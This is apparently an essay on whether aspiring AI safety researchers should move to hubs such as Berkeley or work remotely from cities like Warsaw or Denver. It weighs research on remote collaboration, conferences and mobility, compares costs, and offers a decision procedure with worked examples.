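The adjusted figures control for field, period, team size, the authors' experience and how well they knew each other, and compare each scientist's remote work with the same scientist's local work. These adjustments shrink the gap for papers from 6 percentage points to 0.9. Part of the drop probably comes from counting teams in neighbouring cities as remote, but most of the raw gap seems to come from differences between the teams and projects, and much less from distance itself.

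Even the smaller gap is a correlation. Scientists choose which projects to do with whom, and they may pursue risky new ideas with nearby colleagues while collecting data with distant ones. In that case the remote papers would be less disruptive even if distance did no harm.

Lin and colleagues think distance does harm by changing who helps form the idea. They examined 89,575 author contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. When the same scientists moved from local to remote teams, the share who helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the share who performed experiments barely changed, from 42% to 43%. An early idea is hard to put into words, so people form it more easily in the same room. Once it has become a protocol or a dataset, they can pass it on in writing.

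The pattern is worst for junior researchers. In local teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however famous either was. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for equally cited authors and 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. A remote newcomer working with a well-known mentor may therefore end up running experiments someone else designed, so it is worth asking for a part in the design.

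The results don't apply directly to AI safety. Lin and colleagues used only journal articles, whereas machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. They also left out single-author papers, so the data don't cover people who work entirely alone. Most importantly, the study looks at whether co-authors are near each other, not whether they are in a hub. Four people who share an office in Warsaw count as a local team, while a Berkeley researcher working with someone in San Francisco probably counts as remote.

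Researchers also dispute the disruption score itself. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, the formula gives that paper the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because no later paper can appear to cite its references. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the apparent decline in disruptive science over the decades to such gaps. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) argues that the decline is real and lists other studies that found it. This dispute is about trends over time, but the gaps could also distort comparisons of local and distant teams if references are missing more often from local teams' papers.

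### Later results that qualify the finding

Chen, Frey and Presidente followed the same group of authors before and after its members split between institutions, which comes closer to showing cause and effect. They counted a team's work as disruptive if its disruption score was in the top tenth. Splitting up reduced the chance of disruptive work, from about 10%, by 0.6 percentage points on average and by more than 2 points in the fourth year after the split.

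The penalty was clear in every period up to 2010, but it was too small to distinguish from zero in the 2010s as a whole, and after 2015 distributed teams did slightly better. Chen and colleagues credit the tools that spread in those years, such as Zoom, Slack and shared documents. As evidence, they found that the penalty was smaller where the co-authors' countries had better broadband.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Lin and colleagues report that the penalty they found persisted when they allowed it to differ between periods. The two studies used the same database and share an author, Frey, but defined disruption and remote teams differently. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations, so the newest scores are the least reliable.

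In the study by Chen and colleagues, over 70% of the teams that changed their way of working went from working in one place to working in several, so most of them had already worked side by side. The result is therefore encouraging for a researcher who goes home after a year with a team, but it is much weaker evidence about strangers who start working together by video call.

The best evidence on video calls comes from experiments by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, described in *Thinking Inside the Box* (Andrews, 2022), an article for Stanford's business school. In a laboratory, teams that met in person thought of 15% to 20% more new uses for frisbees and bubble wrap than teams that met by video. The gap was about 15% among 1,490 engineers thinking about real products at a company with offices in five countries, and the in-person ideas differed more from one another. The researchers tracked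 eye movements and concluded that staring at a screen narrows people's thinking.

Teams on video chose the best idea from their list as well as in-person teams did, perhaps better, and trusted each other as much. Remote collaborators could therefore save visits for inventing new projects and choose among those projects later on a call. People also think of ideas alone, and *The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* argues that remote work helps with this by letting them protect long stretches of uninterrupted time.

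Evidence on whole careers is less favourable to moving. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, followed 11,535 American academics who changed university between 2011 and 2020. After accounting for the path each was already on, they found no lasting gain in papers or citations, even for people who moved to more prestigious universities. A comparison with similar colleagues who stayed also showed almost no difference. The clearest change was a rise of about two percentage points in the share of the movers' co-authors who were new.

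Those academics already had secure posts, graduate students and their own research agendas. A recent graduate in Warsaw has none of these and may have more to gain from a hub. For an established researcher, the study is a good reason to doubt that moving will improve their work. Yan and Ni also describe a selection effect that applies to AI safety hubs. People often move while their careers are already improving, so comparing their output before and after overstates the effect of moving.

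Moving can also weaken ties at home. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) shows that scholars who emigrate switch from working mainly with people in their country of origin to working mainly with those in their new one. This matters for someone who hopes to build up AI safety research in Poland and is considering leaving.

Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, studied 1.6 million arXiv preprints. After the pandemic began, co-authors were further apart on average, and preprints on subjects other than Covid received fewer citations in their first year. The paper suggests that researchers missed spontaneous conversations, which is possible, but many other things changed after 2020, and Lin and colleagues found that papers by more distant teams receive more citations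 on average. Of these studies, the arXiv one is the weakest evidence against remote work.

### The case for staying

On the budgets set out earlier, a year of independent research costs more than twice as much in Berkeley as in Warsaw. People who move also lose support that no grant replaces, such as a grandmother who collects the children from school. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?* warns that moving can destroy nearly all of someone's social capital, meaning the friends, relatives and former colleagues who would help if the plan failed.

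People also overestimate what they will find when they move. One community events organiser has watched people have a great weekend at a Berkeley conference, move there, and discover that half of their new friends lived in Austin, Seattle or New York and the other half were often busy with their jobs. After a similar weekend in New York, the organiser noticed that the people they liked most came from Boston and moved to Boston instead, which they still consider an excellent decision. Before choosing a city, it's worth listing where the people one actually talks to live.

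The person who praised their summer in Berkeley warned a year later that much of the benefit had depended on having a good office and being outgoing, and that people without these often got much less from the trip. They added that perhaps as many people disliked the place as liked it, some because everyone seemed to hold the same views. A critic had already objected that the original advice read like a guide to social climbing, and that learning how people in Berkeley talk takes time away from learning mathematics.

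Living elsewhere may protect a researcher's independence. People in London and the Bay Area already disagree about priorities, so each group can challenge the other. One defender of concentration thinks people worry too much about losing this independence. They argue that very capable people do their best work only when others nearby can recognise it, and that this benefit outweighs the harm of a few groups getting stuck on a bad idea. Both views could be right, but a field whose members mostly live in one area can't easily find out which of its ideas are bad.

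The case for staying is strongest for work that people already do in writing, such as a proof, a replication or a test of a public model, because a stranger in any city can check it. The mathematicians Kosoy and Murfet shaped research agendas this way. The case is weakest for work that needs unreleased models, since most jobs with access to them are in or near an office.

### Visits, conferences and a desk at home

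Unusually good evidence on conferences comes from 2012, when the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting at short notice because of Hurricane Isaac. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin compared people who would have attended with similar academics and found that the cancellation reduced a person's chance of later writing an article with another would-be attendee by 16%. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, the would-be attendees were expected to produce 624 joint papers but published 548. The drop in collaboration was largest among academics at distant institutions whose research was closely related.

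The hurricane was outside anyone's control, so this is much better evidence than a survey of satisfied attendees. However, it covers only the number of joint papers, not whether the missing 76 would have been any good. This suggests that a remote researcher would do better to pick a conference where several people work on nearly the same question, even if a larger one has more famous speakers.

*Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) followed hundreds of scientists at small conferences where the organisers assigned some people to interact more than others. Those assigned more interaction had over eight times the odds of starting a collaboration. If the usual chance were 2%, eight times the odds would raise it to about 14%. A visitor therefore probably has a better chance of starting a collaboration by working with the same three or four people several times than by having twenty separate coffees.

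| Option | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One to three months in a hub | People deciding whether to move, or starting a project with someone there | Paying rent in two places, and leave from a job |
| A conference | Anyone with a specific question and a list of people to meet | A few days, with senior people often booked up |
| A team week every few months | Remote employees and existing teams | No use to someone without a team |
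| A shared office at home | People who lack company and routine | Colleagues may work on unrelated subjects |

Some programmes pay for a stay in a hub, as BlueDot does for its Deep Field fellows. A researcher who pays for their own trip could ask to use a desk at a space like Mox. Visitors to a country often aren't allowed to work there, so anyone planning to do paid work during the visit should check the rules first.

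Team weeks are probably most useful at the start of a project, when people are still deciding what to do. The Future of Life Institute holds two full-team meetings a year, which would suit this purpose if each began a new round of projects. A week of progress reports isn't worth the fares, because everyone could have read them at home.

### The proposal for more hubs

Building hubs where researchers already live is an alternative to moving them to existing ones. A 2026 LessWrong essay proposed shared AI safety offices in cities that have many technical workers but no such office, including Seattle, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. The offices would house new organisations, independent researchers and the remote staff of organisations elsewhere. The essay's main argument is about mid-career people, who find it much harder than graduates to leave a city.

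The author listed four objections to the idea:

- The people able to set up a good office could be doing something more valuable.
- A city needs an office before its community will grow, but nobody wants to open one for a community that doesn't exist.
- Offices are expensive, although the author thought money was not the field's main shortage.
- Concentration may be so useful that drawing people away from the Bay Area, London or Washington does net harm, even if a new office helps those who can't move.

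In 2021, a reader told Habryka's colleagues about a friend in finance who wanted to work on AI safety but didn't want to leave a city, a partner and a house for the Bay Area. One of the colleagues replied that they would love to build campuses of 50 to 200 people elsewhere, but that founding teams were hard to find outside the Bay Area, where several organisations already existed when they opened their office.

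To get round this, the founder of the Lisbon hub has proposed that an experienced founder spend three to six months in a new city, set up a hub with a local person who owns it from the start, and then advise remotely. The target is at least four hubs in a year, each with at least five people going on to fellowships or jobs. One sceptic replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, which a visitor doesn't have, and that giving existing advisers more time would achieve the same thing.

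Cost is a weaker objection to an office if the office starts small. Supporting one independent researcher in Berkeley instead of Warsaw costs an extra $46,000 a year, which would rent a room in Warsaw at about $3,800 a month. If ten people used the room, all ten would have company for the extra cost of one move. They would get little of the technical feedback or access to jobs that Berkeley offers unless some of them worked on the same problem, so the room would help an existing team most.

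Whether the objection about concentration holds depends on who would use the office. An organiser can ask every member what they would have done without it. If most say they would have left the field or carried on alone, the office draws few people away from the hubs. If half were about to move to a hub, it might be doing harm. A funder could pay for one room for a year and set the number of regular users needed to renew it. The funder would then not have to decide in advance whether hubs should come before or after the people who need them.

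### A procedure for deciding

1. Start with the kind of work. Someone who wants access to unreleased models should apply to the companies and expect to move. Someone who is still looking for a research question would benefit from being near others for a while. A person with a clear question that they can answer with public models doesn't need to move for the research.
2. Consider career stage. The study of the retailer's engineers suggests that a graduate should give an office more weight than a salary difference. Experienced people can give it less, except in their first few months in a new field.
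3. Give remote work a fair trial, for about six months, with a weekly call with a mentor or peer and a monthly one with somebody in a hub. A bad half-year spent entirely alone is evidence against isolation, and moving is only one cure for that.
4. Visit before moving, and decide beforehand what the visit should test. In the month before, hold ten video calls with people in the hub. During the visit, meet ten comparable people. Three months later, count how many from each group have commented on a draft, offered an introduction or changed the research plan. If the calls did almost as well, the hub adds little that calls can't supply. The visitor should also spend some ordinary weekdays there, since nobody lives at a conference.
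5. Set a date and a sum of money at which to stop, and tell someone else what they are. A person who moves for a year could review the decision after six months and keep enough for the journey home and three months' rent.

Comparing the ten calls with the ten meetings can't give a precise answer, because the groups are tiny and the visitor knows which conversations were in person. It still makes the visitor less likely to assume the two weeks were useful because they were pleasant.

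### A recent graduate in Warsaw

Suppose a graduate in Warsaw has finished a cohort course and one remote project, and wants to do interpretability research. The graduate has good reason to spend time in a hub, because they have few commitments, still need to learn how to choose experiments, and are at the stage when an office helps most.

These figures use the earlier illustrative budgets for independent researchers.

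| One year | Cost |
|---|---|
| Living in Berkeley, with one conference every six months | $88,000 |
| Living in Warsaw, with two hub visits of a week or two | $42,000 |
| The two visits alone | $6,000 |

The average BlueDot Career Transition Grant, about $63,000, would last less than nine months in Berkeley and 18 months in Warsaw. The graduate would also need a suitable visa to stay in California for a year.

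An in-person fellowship such as MATS pays and houses its fellows and sponsors a visa if they need one. Fellows also have a mentor and a team from the first day, while someone who moves alone has to find both. It therefore makes sense to apply to MATS, LASR Labs and ERA before spending savings on a move.

If all three say no, the graduate should do another remote project and make one $3,000 visit at the start of it. London may be the better destination because it is much closer. The second visit should depend on what came of the first. After two rounds of applications without an offer, an ordinary technical job in Warsaw with ten hours a week of safety research would be a reasonable next step. The job would build engineering skills that fellowship selectors want, and the graduate could apply again a year later with more work to show.

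### An engineer in Denver with two children

Suppose an engineer in Denver has run large computer systems for 15 years and has a partner with a job and two children at school. The engineer wants to build software for testing models. Others can review that work from a distance because it has written specifications and public code, and the engineer already knows how to finish projects unsupervised. Everything except the engineer's lack of safety experience favours staying.

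The figures below are illustrative, and a family should replace each one with its own quotes.

| First year | Family moves to Berkeley | Engineer makes two two-week visits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rent and childcare | $45,000 | $2,000 |
| Moving the household | $10,000 | None |
| Partner's lost pay while looking for work | $30,000 | None |
| Flights, room and food | None | $6,000 |
| **Total** | **$85,000** | **$8,000** |

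A hub salary could cover much of this. At Resolution, for example, the lowest level of engineer earns $95,000 a year more in the Berkeley office than remotely. If tax took 35% of the difference, the office job would pay about $62,000 more a year after tax. The family would be $23,000 worse off after the first year, then gain about $17,000 a year and break even early in the third year. The calculation assumes the partner finds an equally good job and the engineer keeps their own. If either assumption fails, the family may have to move again.

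The engineer should therefore look for a remote job first, starting with employers like FAR.AI that hire outside their own city, and show some public work on testing tools. The first visit should come at the start of the job, when a newcomer needs the most help. The second could come six months later, when the team is choosing its next project, so that the engineer can help choose it.

If a year of applications brings no remote offer, the family could consider a trial move over a summer, when the children would miss no school and the partner may be able to take leave. They should agree beforehand what would make them stay, such as a written offer at a salary that covers the extra rent. Otherwise, they would go home in August, and the engineer could keep contributing to public testing tools from Denver.
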